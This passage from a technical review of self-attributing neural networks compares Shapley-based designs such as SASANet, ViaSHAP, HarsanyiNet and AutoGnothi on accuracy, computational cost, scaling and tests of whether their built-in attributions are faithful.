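| 1/2 | 0.989 | 0.869 |
| 1/4 | 0.986 | 0.785 |
| 1/8 | 0.987 | 0.795 |
| 1/16 | 0.972 | 0.620 |
| 1/32 | 0.952 | 0.555 |

The researchers conclude that the smallest branches explain worse because they lack capacity, yet those branches have by far the best deletion scores. They calculated each explainer's scores with its own surrogate, not with the original classifier. A small surrogate probably loses confidence sooner when patches are missing, which would lower the areas under both the insertion and deletion curves, however the patches are ranked. Scoring a random ranking on each surrogate would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

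Naouar and colleagues tested OFA on nine medical datasets using symmetric relevance gain, a measure that combines adding and removing patches in order of importance. OFA scored highest on all nine. On blood-cell images it scored 65.4, compared with 36.5 for gradients and −7.4 for attention weights. On retina images its lead over gradients was only 20.3 to 18.3. OFA also scored highest on every dataset under a second version of the measure, which also accounts for the size of the attributions. Gradients and attention weights were the only baselines. Without a comparison with ViT Shapley or another learned explainer, the results do not show whether computing the prediction from the attributions improved the attributions.

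Fan and colleagues made a much broader comparison on ImageNet. Their AOPC measure is the average fall in confidence when the most important pixels change. SaCo measures how well the attributions match the actual effects of changing groups of pixels. They also turned the heat maps into outlines and compared the outlines with hand-labelled objects. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

| Network and explanation | AOPC | SaCo | Pixels labelled correctly (%) |
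|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attributing transformer | 0.803 | 0.520 | 83.8 |
| Self-attributing ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.519 | 85.8 |
| HarsanyiNet | 0.798 | 0.515 | 83.2 |
| BagNet | 0.794 | 0.512 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary transformer with TokenTM | 0.755 | 0.483 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary transformer with ViT Shapley | 0.676 | 0.410 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with FastSHAP | 0.683 | 0.320 | 73.9 |

TokenTM is a post-hoc method for transformers, and BagNet is a network that classifies from small patches. The two self-attributing networks by Fan and colleagues perform much better than the post-hoc methods. However, each self-explaining network was tested on its own predictions, so the scores reflect both the quality of the explanation and how the network responds to missing pixels. A network trained on masked images and discouraged from using interactions should respond more predictably, making it easier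 to explain.

HarsanyiNet computes exact Shapley values for the locations in its feature map, yet its AOPC and SaCo scores are slightly worse than those of networks that only learn to approximate their Shapley values. BagNet, which has no Shapley constraint, scores almost as well as HarsanyiNet. These differences in scores therefore cannot show which network has the smaller attribution error.

Scoring explanations against object outlines can penalise accurate ones. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate explanation should highlight the water, which lowers its score. On another measure of overlap with the outlines, BagNet scored 66.8, between the self-attributing ResNet-50 at 67.0 and the self-attributing transformer at 66.4.

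### Comparing with the Shapley values themselves

Neither *Gnothi Seauton* nor Naouar and colleagues compare their attributions with converged Shapley values. Fan and colleagues analyze estimation errors in an appendix, but their main evidence is the removal tests and object outlines.

Direct comparisons are possible on a smaller scale. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports the errors of Shapley estimates for image classifiers with 14 to 16 players, including a vision transformer with 16 image regions. Sixteen regions have 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate in full. A researcher could train any of the three designs with 16 large patches and measure its attribution error exactly.

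Grouping the 196 patches into regions after training would not be an equivalent test, because a region's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its patches' values. If a score depends on three patches being visible together, each patch receives a third of it. If two of those patches are merged, the merged pair and the remaining patch each receive half, although the pair's original values sum to two thirds. A network that gives exact values for patches could therefore appear wrong when tested on regions.

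*HiLRP* (2026) presents a post-hoc method for vision transformers. Its criteria include whether attributions agree with Shapley values and whether they add up correctly. Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, failed both criteria on networks with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention.

### Extensions to text

AutoGnothi also works with BERT, a transformer for text, and treats words or parts of words as the players. On Yelp reviews, it scored 0.959 on insertion and 0.100 on deletion. An adapted version of ViT Shapley scored 0.962 and 0.173, and KernelSHAP scored 0.889 and 0.462. As with images, the attributions are a second output and describe the surrogate.

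Fan and colleagues extend their network to matching pictures with captions. They start from a version of CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in a common space, and retrain only the image part. The network scores each patch's similarity to the caption and adds these scores to get the total similarity. In a test that used captions to find images in the MS COCO dataset and counted only the top result, the network scored 0.168 on insertion, compared with 0.158 for ECLIP, the best earlier method. Deletion improved to 0.118 from 0.125. The players are still image patches, so the attributions do not show which words in the caption mattered.

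Language-only work has mostly kept the explanation separate from the model or used another kind of attribution. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a post-hoc explainer, like FastSHAP, to predict a text classifier's Shapley values, partly because values estimated by sampling change noticeably with the random seed, especially for long texts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes input attribution a training requirement, but defines it as the effect of removing each token, the unit of text the model reads. This effect is a feature's marginal contribution when it joins last, whereas a Shapley value averages the feature's marginal contributions over all orders. In the running example, removing one feature at a time gives 11, 9 and 6. These sum to 26, but the output is 11, so a network could not add them to get its prediction.

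Language models that generate text raise a further difficulty because they usually choose words partly at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies Shapley values to decision-support systems that use such models and shows that the usual axioms hold only for some implementations. If two runs on the same coalition give different answers, a word with no effect can appear to contribute. A self-attributing language model would therefore need a value function with a fixed output for each coalition, such as the probability of a particular answer, for its attributions to be exact Shapley values.

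## What the constraint costs in accuracy and computation

The Shapley constraint can reduce a network's accuracy in two ways. The shallow Shapley Explanation Network and HarsanyiNet can represent only some functions, and no amount of training lets them learn the others. SASANet, ViaSHAP and the newer image networks allow any function, but they are harder to train because they must output a number for every feature and also handle masked inputs.

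### Why the constraint excludes no predictor in principle

For any function F, if a value function equals F(x) when all features are present and a constant φ₀ when none are, its Shapley values sum to F(x) − φ₀ by efficiency. A network that outputs those Shapley values and adds φ₀ therefore makes the same predictions as F. A neural additive model cannot match every F, because each of its attributions depends on one feature alone.

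This argument places no limit on the size of the network. Chen and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Therefore, even if a small network can compute F, a network of similar size may be unable to compute all n Shapley values. If the network's size is fixed, the designer may have to accept a simpler function or less accurate attributions.

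The difficulty also depends on what the outputs for masked inputs must represent. If a network may output φ₀ for every incomplete input, an existing classifier can be converted without losing accuracy or adding computation, but every feature then gets the same attribution, which is uninformative. SASANet avoids this by training on partial inputs, which is a much larger task. With 30 features, it has to predict from about a billion subsets instead of only the complete set, although many of these prediction tasks are closely related.

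### Accuracy when the architecture restricts the function

Wang and colleagues compared their deep network with an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of layers, channels and parameters. The deep network was slightly more accurate on all three image datasets. It classified 82.06 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 79.96 per cent for the ordinary network. The figures were 99.50 and 99.17 per cent on MNIST, and 91.95 and 91.68 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

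This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the constraint, but it favours the Shapley network, which needs roughly four times as much computation as a plain network with the same number of parameters. A designer could use the extra computation for a larger plain network.

Both networks were also far less accurate than the best CIFAR-10 model of the time, which reached 99.70 per cent. Since the plain network trailed it by almost 20 points, most of the gap must come from the small architecture and simple training, not from the Shapley modules. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these modules reduce accuracy only slightly in a modest convolutional network, but it does not show how much they would reduce it in a strong one.

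The tabular results are less informative about how much limiting interactions reduces accuracy, because the data hardly require interactions. On Yeast, a generalized additive model, which leaves out all interactions, had the highest accuracy, 59.7 per cent, compared with 58.5 for the deep Shapley network, 57.7 for the shallow one and about 57.5 for two plain networks. On Breast Cancer, the additive model scored 96.9 per cent and both Shapley networks scored about 96.

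Chen and colleagues report that the shallow network classified only 40.18 per cent of MNIST digits and 20.48 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They attribute the low accuracy to the limit on interactions, but that cannot fully explain it, because a shallow network that covers every pixel can represent a linear classifier, and linear classifiers recognise around 90 per cent of MNIST digits.

Weight sharing is a more likely cause. In Wang and colleagues' image design, every position uses the same inner function, as in an ordinary convolution, and the network then sums over positions. If the shallow network in the test had this form, moving a stroke to another part of the picture would hardly have changed its output. Using a separate inner function for each position would remove this problem without allowing larger interactions.

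HarsanyiNet was much more accurate than the two Shapley Explanation Networks, reaching 99.16 per cent on MNIST and 89.34 per cent on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues do not compare its accuracy with that of any other network. They trained ordinary networks of similar size to compare training times, but do not report how accurate those networks were.

They also tested HarsanyiNet and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with small, deliberate changes to the pixels. HarsanyiNet classified 13.83 per cent correctly and ResNet-18 8.21 per cent, but the paper doesn't give ResNet-18's accuracy on the original images. Such networks usually exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, so HarsanyiNet is probably a few percentage points less accurate on the original images, though differences in training could explain some of the gap.

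Two harder datasets do have baselines from other papers. On photographs of 102 flower species, HarsanyiNet reached 95.48 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.9 for a ResNet-50, so its error rate was more than twice as high. On chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, it reached 96.75 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a specialised network. However, HarsanyiNet started from features computed by a pretrained VGG-16. Training ordinary layers on the same features would have been a better test of how much the AND gates reduce accuracy.

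### Two accuracies for the same network

When Chen and colleagues reran the deep Shapley Explanation Network, its accuracy on images was much lower than Wang and colleagues had reported.

| Data | Deep network, original paper (%) | Deep network, rerun (%) | HarsanyiNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50 | 93.85 | 99.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.06 | 73.51 | 89.34 |
| Yeast | 58.5 | 59.70 | 59.91 |

The gap seems specific to the image version, because the results for Yeast agree to within about a point. Differences in preprocessing, training length or network size could all contribute. Wang and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and 60 on CIFAR-10, with randomly cropped images. An unlucky random start probably doesn't explain the gap, because the rerun accuracies for images are the best of ten attempts.

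The MNIST rerun probably understates what the design can do, since its accuracy of 93.85 per cent is only slightly better than a linear classifier's. The original figures are also more useful for judging how the constraint affects accuracy, because they include a plain network trained in the same way. If the true CIFAR-10 accuracy were 73.51 per cent and the plain network still reached 79.96, the deep network's small advantage would become a deficit of more than six points.

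The choice of figures matters less for the comparison with HarsanyiNet on CIFAR-10, where HarsanyiNet leads by either 7 or 16 points. On MNIST, HarsanyiNet is more accurate than the rerun network but slightly less accurate than the one in the original paper.

### Accuracy when the function is unrestricted

Sun and colleagues tuned every model separately for each dataset and averaged the results of ten tests, so their baselines are stronger than most in this literature. The table shows the area under the curve for SASANet, a plain multilayer perceptron, two earlier self-attributing designs and LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees.

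| Model | Income | Higgs | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASANet | 0.9542 | 0.8721 | 0.9674 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.9518 | 0.8771 | 0.9621 |
| LightGBM | 0.9566 | 0.8459 | 0.9737 |
| Neural additive model | 0.9506 | 0.7751 | 0.9590 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.9416 | 0.7556 | 0.8916 |

Higgs is the most informative of the three datasets because it requires interactions. The neural additive model falls 0.102 below the multilayer perceptron, and SASANet recovers about 95 per cent of that difference. The remaining loss of 0.005 is small but real, since the standard deviation between tests was 0.0001 for both networks. On Income and Fraud, the additive model is already within 0.004 of the perceptron, so any benefit from interactions is hard to measure.

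SASANet has a higher area under the curve than the perceptron on the Fraud dataset. The perceptron has a higher average precision (0.8167 versus 0.8124), a measure that gives more weight to finding rare positive cases, but its results varied between tests by more than this difference.

The fourth dataset, about insurance customers, is poor evidence of SASANet's accuracy at regression. The labels record a yes-or-no outcome, and 238 of the 4,000 test cases are positive. Predicting the training average of about 6 per cent for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of 0.2366. SASANet's error was slightly worse, at 0.2375, and even the best model, the perceptron, only reached 0.2310.

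The comparison with the perceptron does not fully isolate the effect of the Shapley constraint either, because SASANet also uses attention and a different feature encoding. When Sun and colleagues removed the module that outputs Shapley values, the area under the curve on Higgs fell to 0.8675, but the remaining module still had to predict from partial inputs. A closer test would train the same attention network only on complete inputs.

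Alkhatib and colleagues compared four versions of ViaSHAP with TabNet, a neural network for tables, and with two tree-based methods, XGBoost and Random Forests. The main version, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network built from smooth curves called splines, had the best average rank across the 25 datasets. Its advantage was statistically significant over TabNet and the two ViaSHAP versions built from multilayer perceptrons, but not over the tree-based methods.

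The results varied considerably between datasets. ViaSHAP had a higher area under the curve than XGBoost on PC2 (0.827 versus 0.646) but a lower one on Electricity (0.930 versus 0.973).

All the models used default settings. Alkhatib and colleagues justify this by noting that neural networks usually need more tuning than tree methods, so the default settings need not favour ViaSHAP. But anyone who cares about accuracy would tune XGBoost before deciding whether to replace it. The average rank is therefore evidence that ViaSHAP is competitive without tuning, but it doesn't show that ViaSHAP matches the best available predictor.

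The two perceptron versions ranked below every competitor, and some of their low scores look like training failures. On the Jannis dataset, the smaller version averaged 0.571 over five random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.159, while the spline version reached 0.864. One successful run near 0.86 and four runs at the chance level of 0.5 would give almost exactly this average and spread. The larger perceptron had a similar result. The Shapley loss may have caused these failures, but testing this would require training the same perceptrons without that loss.

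Alkhatib and colleagues did run this control for the spline version, and the network trained with the Shapley loss predicted significantly better than an identical network trained without it. This is the cleanest test of the constraint among the tabular experiments.

One plausible reason is that the loss acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise. It trains the network on masked inputs and penalises interactions, and both could help an untuned model on a small table. Ordinary regularisation might give a plain network the same benefit, so the result does not show that Shapley attributions generally improve accuracy. In ShapPFN, a higher weight on a similar loss made the predictions worse.

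Among the image designs, AutoGnothi loses no accuracy because its classifier stays frozen. Fan and colleagues' network and OFA retrain the predictor, so their accuracy can change. Both start from pretrained networks, so a researcher could easily test the effect by fine-tuning the same network with the weight on the Shapley loss set to zero and comparing the two accuracies. Good scores on removal tests can't replace this comparison, because they measure how predictions change when patches are removed, not how often the network is right.

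### The cost of training

HarsanyiNet takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Chen and colleagues measured 205.0 seconds per epoch for HarsanyiNet and 106.7 for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 243.3 and 127.0 on MNIST, and 5.0 and 1.9 on the census data.

A Shapley Explanation Network takes extra computation because it runs each inner function 2ᵏ times for a group of k features. Every prediction requires all these runs, so the same increase applies after training.

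ViaSHAP and the image designs do most of their extra computation during training. By default, ViaSHAP runs the network on each complete input and on 32 masked versions of it, one per coalition, plus once on an all-baseline input that a whole batch can share. Using one coalition per input worked almost as well and takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Alkhatib and colleagues found that training tends to take longer to converge as the weight on the Shapley loss rises.

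Fan and colleagues' loss needs only one masked run per image, which takes less computation in their transformer than a run on the complete image. OFA uses 32 masks per image, which is closer to ViaSHAP's default. AutoGnothi trains only its side branch, but in two stages.

SASANet has a separate output for each feature at each position, which requires a lot of computation when there are many features. Higgs, with 28 features, requires 784 outputs, and an image with 196 patches and 1,000 classes would require about 38 million. Sun and colleagues also tested a version with one output per feature, which would require 196,000 for the same image. On Higgs, this version lowered the area under the curve from 0.8721 to 0.8656, a drop larger than the difference between SASANet and the perceptron.

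The lost accuracy and added computation should be compared with what a separate explainer requires, including its own training. On Higgs, Sun and colleagues trained SASANet on the full dataset but could not finish training FastSHAP in a reasonable time.

### The time to explain a prediction

Wang and colleagues timed explanations for an untrained deep network with 16 features. They also timed post-hoc methods on two plain networks, one matched to it in computation time and the other in number of parameters. The table gives CPU time in seconds, apparently the total for 1,000 explanations.

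| Method | Deep Shapley network | Plain network, equal computation time | Plain network, equal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in attributions | 20.5 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 46.1 | 83.4 | 8.6 |
| KernelSHAP, 77 samples | 72.6 | 201.9 | 13.5 |
| KernelSHAP, default | 598.8 | 789.1 | 142.9 |

The Shapley network's built-in attributions were more than twice as fast as running DeepSHAP on the same network, and 29 times as fast as running KernelSHAP with its default number of samples. But someone who has not yet chosen a model could use the smaller plain network instead. DeepSHAP and 77-sample KernelSHAP both produced attributions for the plain network faster than the Shapley network produced its own. KernelSHAP with its default samples took seven times as long on the plain network as the built-in attributions took on the Shapley network, so which option is faster depends on how accurate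 the post-hoc values need to be.

The sizes of the two plain networks also show how slowly the Shapley modules ran on this hardware. The network matched by computation time had eight layers of 1,800 units, and the one matched by parameters had eleven layers of 123, so the first had about 150 times as many weights. The fourfold increase in arithmetic therefore understates the slowdown, probably because a processor handles a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

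SASANet has a clearer speed advantage. It explained 1,000 cases in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 38 to 91 seconds, depending on the dataset. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around each input, took from 27 minutes to more than three hours. FastSHAP was as fast as SASANet where Sun and colleagues managed to train it. Compared with a trained explainer such as FastSHAP, self-attribution therefore avoids separate training but saves little or no time per explanation.

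AutoGnothi adds a branch that runs beside the classifier and requires extra computation, but the branch can be small. If it is one-eighth as wide as the classifier, each of its fully connected layers has one sixty-fourth as many weights as the corresponding classifier layer. Even with the layers that connect it to the classifier, the branch should add only a few per cent to the total.

### How far the designs have scaled

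The largest training set in the tabular experiments is Higgs, with 10 million cases. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so the number of cases is not the main obstacle for SASANet. But the tables it was tested on are narrow, with at most 85 features. The widest table in ViaSHAP's main tests has 220 features but far less training data.

The largest image dataset used with these networks is ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on it, with 196 patches as the players. HarsanyiNet's own experiments computed exact Shapley values for up to 256 locations per image. The deep Shapley Explanation Network assigned attributions to all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, but without a guarantee that they were Shapley values.

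The image designs also use the largest networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and a base-size vision transformer has about 86 million. Pretraining makes this scale practical, since the designer only has to adapt a network that already recognises images. Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP versions of three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and U-Net) without pretraining, but only on CIFAR-10.

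AutoGnothi adds attributions to BERT, a text model, but none of these designs computes a generative language model's output from Shapley values. The number of attributions alone would make this difficult. A model that has read 1,000 tokens and chooses the next from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 100 million attributions for each token it generates, unless the designer computed them for only a few candidate tokens or grouped the input into larger pieces.

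## Testing whether the explanation matches the computation

Papers on self-attributing networks often call their attributions faithful but use the word for different claims. Chen and colleagues call the Shapley value relatively faithful because no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Sun and colleagues want attributions that convey a network's prediction logic, and test for this by masking features. Ji and colleagues describe self-interpretable networks as encoding the reasoning process in their architecture. A network's attributions can satisfy the axioms exactly and still give a reader no information about its internal reasoning.

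### Four meanings of "faithful"

The weakest claim is that the attributions sum to the output, which anyone can check by adding them up. A network that computes its prediction as that sum always passes this check, however it divides the total among the inputs.

A stronger claim is that the attributions equal the Shapley values of the stated value function. Testing this requires running the network on every coalition, or a large sample of them, and measuring how much the attributions differ from the Shapley values computed from that value function.

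Someone may also claim that the value function describes how the model behaves on realistic inputs. A researcher can test this when features have only a few possible values. Suppose 200 people in the Income data share the same three known values, and the network gives them an average probability of 0.30 from their complete records. Its output for those three values alone should then correspond to a probability of about 0.30. For baseline replacement, a researcher could train a classifier to tell masked inputs from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the value function depends on inputs unlike the data.

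The strongest claim about the attributions is that they describe the network's internal steps. Testing this requires changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Additive self-attribution passes this test at the last step, because changing an attribution changes the output by the same amount. But that step only adds up the attributions, so passing doesn't show that they describe the many layers of computation before it.

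The table shows how far the evidence supports each claim.

| Network | Attributions sum to output | Equal Shapley values | Value function fits realistic inputs | Describe internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Shapley Explanation Network | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not tested | Final sum only |
| Deep Shapley Explanation Network | Guaranteed | Measured, with clear errors | Not tested | Final sum only |
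| HarsanyiNet | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not tested | Unsupported |
| SASANet | Guaranteed, with a constant | Measured, with small errors | Partly measured | Final sum only |
| ViaSHAP and ShapPFN | Guaranteed, with a constant in some versions | Measured, with errors that vary by dataset | Not tested | Final sum only |
| Fan and colleagues' networks and OFA | Guaranteed for the class scores | Little direct evidence | Not tested | Final sum only |
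| AutoGnothi | Not guaranteed | No direct comparison | Partly measured, for the surrogate | Unsupported |

HarsanyiNet has an unfavorable entry for internal steps because the network computes its output from its units, and the attributions only regroup the same terms afterward. Each unit is a real intermediate value with a known feature set, so a developer could reveal much more by showing the units themselves than by showing the Shapley values. Even then, the feature set of a unit in a late block would not describe the chain of weighted sums and gates that produced its value.

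### Different mechanisms with the same Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses only a model's outputs on coalitions. If two networks give the same output for every masked version of an input, they have the same Shapley values at that input, even if they compute those outputs differently.

Two networks can compute their outputs differently and still have the same Shapley values. For example, with two binary features and baselines of zero, one network could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and another x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three inputs, so at (1, 1) both have a Shapley value of ½ for each feature.

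Their hidden units compute different functions, though. At (1, 1), forcing the first network's hidden unit to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. The second network's hidden unit is already zero there, so forcing it to zero has no effect. That unit affects the output only when x₁ is present without x₂, where it cancels x₁. Neither attribution error nor a removal test can distinguish these networks, because both use only the outputs on masked inputs.

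An attribution can even be zero for a feature that controls the computation. One example is the earlier classifier that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0, with all eight inputs equally likely. At (1, 1, 1) the Shapley values are 0, 3/8 and 1/8. The value for x₁ is zero because learning it after x₂ alone raises the expected output by 1/4, while learning it after x₃ alone lowers it by 1/4. A program that implements this rule literally would use x₁ to choose a branch and never read x₃, even though x₃ has a larger attribution than x₁.

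Shapley values also discard information about the game, which is why an additive function could have the same Shapley values as the running example. At (1, 1), the functions x₁x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ both have Shapley values of ½ and ½, but setting x₂ to zero reduces the first output to 0 and the second only to ½. With the value of the empty coalition fixed, a game with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 other coalition values, which the explanation reduces to n numbers (seven to three when n = 3).

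Comparing explanations for several inputs recovers some of this information. At (1, 0), both features have Shapley values of zero for the product, while x₁ has a value of ½ for the sum. But a rejected loan applicant usually sees the explanation for only one decision.

The network that produces the attributions also needs explaining. SASANet's second module processes the complete input with attention before it outputs any attribution, so a user can learn that a long credit history added 40 points but not why it added 40 rather than 10.

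One could treat an attribution as a prediction and compute its Shapley values. In the running example, the attribution of x₁ is 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃, which equals 5.5 at (1, 1, 1). The Shapley values of this expression are about 3.42 for x₁, 1.42 for x₂ and 0.67 for x₃. The other two features therefore account for more than a third of x₁'s attribution. This problem does not arise in a generalized additive model, because each attribution depends on only one feature.

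### Removal tests on the built-in attributions

Sun and colleagues masked up to five of the highest-ranked features in each test case and measured how well SASANet still predicted the labels. They compared its built-in ranking with rankings from KernelSHAP and FastSHAP. The table gives average precision with five features masked. A lower score means that the network relied more on the features ranked highest.

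| Data | Nothing masked | SASANet's top five | KernelSHAP's top five | FastSHAP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.686 | 0.361 | 0.518 | 0.613 |
| Higgs | 0.884 | 0.632 | 0.760 | – |
| Fraud | 0.812 | 0.526 | 0.627 | 0.809 |

The built-in ranking did best on all three datasets. It also did best on Income in the reverse test, which starts with no features and adds the highest-ranked ones. With five features, average precision was 0.617 for the built-in ranking, 0.528 for KernelSHAP's and 0.346 for FastSHAP's. Because SASANet accepts any subset of features, neither test had to replace missing features with artificial values.

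This is good evidence that the built-in ranking matches how SASANet responds to missing features. But SASANet's attributions describe the game defined by those responses, whereas KernelSHAP's describe the marginal game. A test that changed features to other values instead of hiding them might favour KernelSHAP.

On the Fraud dataset, masking the five features FastSHAP ranked highest hardly changed the score, and adding its top feature alone gave an average precision of 0.004, when random guessing would give about 0.002. A ranking this poor suggests that something went wrong in training FastSHAP, so the comparison is weak evidence about learned explainers in general.

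FastSHAP's attribution error on Income was nevertheless slightly smaller than KernelSHAP's. Two sets of attributions can have similar errors but very different rankings, because an error of the same size may shift every value a little or swap the most important features. Conversely, doubling every attribution leaves the ranking and the removal score unchanged but makes all the amounts wrong.

A ranking based on exact Shapley values can do worse than another ranking on a removal test. Take f = 4 max(x₁, x₂) + 1.5x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with baselines of zero. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1.5. Removing x₁ leaves the output at 5.5 because x₂ keeps the maximum at 1, while removing x₃, the lowest-ranked feature, reduces the output to 4. If the test removes two features, the Shapley ranking does better, because removing x₁ and x₂ reduces the output to 1.5. The result depends on how many features the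 tester removes and on how much the features duplicate one another.

In three tests on MNIST, Wang and colleagues compared their deep network's built-in attributions with gradients, gradients times the input, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input), DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. The last two pass contributions backwards through the network.

The digit-flipping test removes pixels that favour the true digit over a chosen alternative and measures how far the log-odds move towards the alternative. The built-in attributions moved them furthest when turning 9 into 1, 4 into 1, 8 into 3 and 8 into 6. Against Integrated Gradients, the paired t-scores ranged from 28 to 57 over about 1,000 images per pair. The average advantages were large, at about 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations, so the high t-scores are not due only to the number of images.

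The built-in attributions also did best when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the remaining activation for the original class. They came second when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should change the output as little as possible.

In these tests, the built-in attributions identified influential pixels better than several fast alternatives. The tests do not establish that the attributions are accurate Shapley values, because they did not include KernelSHAP or any other method that converges on the Shapley values with enough samples. When Chen and colleagues tested the same design on MNIST, it had a large attribution error, so a network can do well on removal tests without closely meeting the Shapley constraint.

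Chen and colleagues did not run removal tests on HarsanyiNet. They reason that its exact Shapley values should perform as Shapley values did in earlier studies, though they acknowledge that Shapley values did not always score best there. But a removal score also depends on how the network responds to missing features, so results for other networks cannot replace tests of HarsanyiNet itself. Fan and colleagues later ran such tests.

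### Explanations that give away the label

A small set of features can appear to explain a prediction because the choice of features reveals the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the complete input and chooses a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. With one such method, L2X, the predictor classified 96.0 per cent of MNIST digits correctly from a single pixel.

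One pixel does not contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor learned to decode. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours such encoding. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each selected feature. When labels are uncertain, different patterns of selected features can encode different probabilities.

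The same methods can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In one of Jethani and colleagues' examples, the sign of feature 11 determines whether the label depends on features 1 to 8 or on features 4 to 10. The selector can use feature 11 to choose the correct group and then leave it out of the explanation, because the predictor can infer the rule from the group it receives. Jethani and colleagues also suggest a medical case in which troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. The explanation could omit the troponin result.

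Retraining does not reliably expose these codes. The removal test ROAR trains a new model on the masked inputs, and that model can learn the same code as the original predictor. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on randomly masked inputs. Since these masks do not depend on the input, their positions carry no information about the label. The evaluator then predicts the label from the features that the explanation selected, and poor predictions suggest that the original predictor relied on a code.

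In theory, an optimal evaluator learns the distribution of labels given any subset of features. But EVAL-X hides each feature with probability one half during training, so for the 784 pixels of MNIST it almost always trains with between 350 and 434 visible. Its predictions from a single pixel therefore depend on extrapolation. Drawing the number of visible features first and then choosing which ones to show, as SASANet's random orders effectively do, would train the evaluator on more small sets.

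Most self-attributing networks add up their final attributions to make a prediction, so the pattern of attributions affects the prediction only through the sum. They have no second component that could use information encoded in that pattern. The deep Shapley Explanation Network is a partial exception, because its later layers take the attributions from earlier layers as input.

The Shapley constraint does not completely rule out codes. An image classifier could assign one particular pixel to each digit. It would recognise the digit in a masked image from the visible pixels, but output evidence for that digit only if the assigned pixel was also visible. If a tenth of the pixels is enough to recognise the digit, then in about 90 per cent of the orders in which pixels can be added, the assigned pixel comes after that point, and all the evidence appears when it is added. Its exact Shapley value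 is therefore about 90 per cent of the total, although it contributed almost nothing to recognising the digit.

Training on labels for masked inputs discourages this behaviour, because the best prediction hardly changes when one uninformative pixel is masked. SASANet and OFA both train this way, and ViaSHAP's loss would penalise the strong interaction between the assigned pixel and the others. HarsanyiNet's attributions do not cover the layers that produce its feature map, so those layers could still contain a hidden code.

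Sun and colleagues' results on Higgs may show a milder version of the problem. When they added features in SASANet's order, average precision was 0.757 with one feature, 0.659 with two and 0.689 with five. A second feature should not make predictions worse if the partial predictions are accurate and the choice of features does not depend on the case. Here the ranking comes from the complete input, so which feature comes first can reveal something about the final prediction. Inaccurate partial predictions could also cause the drop. Average precision fell similarly with KernelSHAP's ranking, from 0.691 to 0.626.

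### The impossibility theorems

Many users use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of methods, these predictions can be no better than random guessing.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom when the empty coalition's value is the model's average output over a baseline distribution, which may consist of a single input. It is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Baseline and marginal Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

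Together, the conditions imply that the attribution of feature j in an additive model must equal fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. The attribution therefore depends on the values of fⱼ at xⱼ and at the baseline points, but not on its slope at xⱼ. Four functions of one feature illustrate this at x = 2 with a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
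|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| Distance between x and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Increasing a feature with a positive attribution does not necessarily increase the output, and the output can still be sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 2 answers "rising" with probability p and "falling" otherwise. The user is right with probability p for the first function and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviours the user wants to distinguish. For each behaviour, it uses the user's worst-case probability of being right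 across the models with that behaviour.

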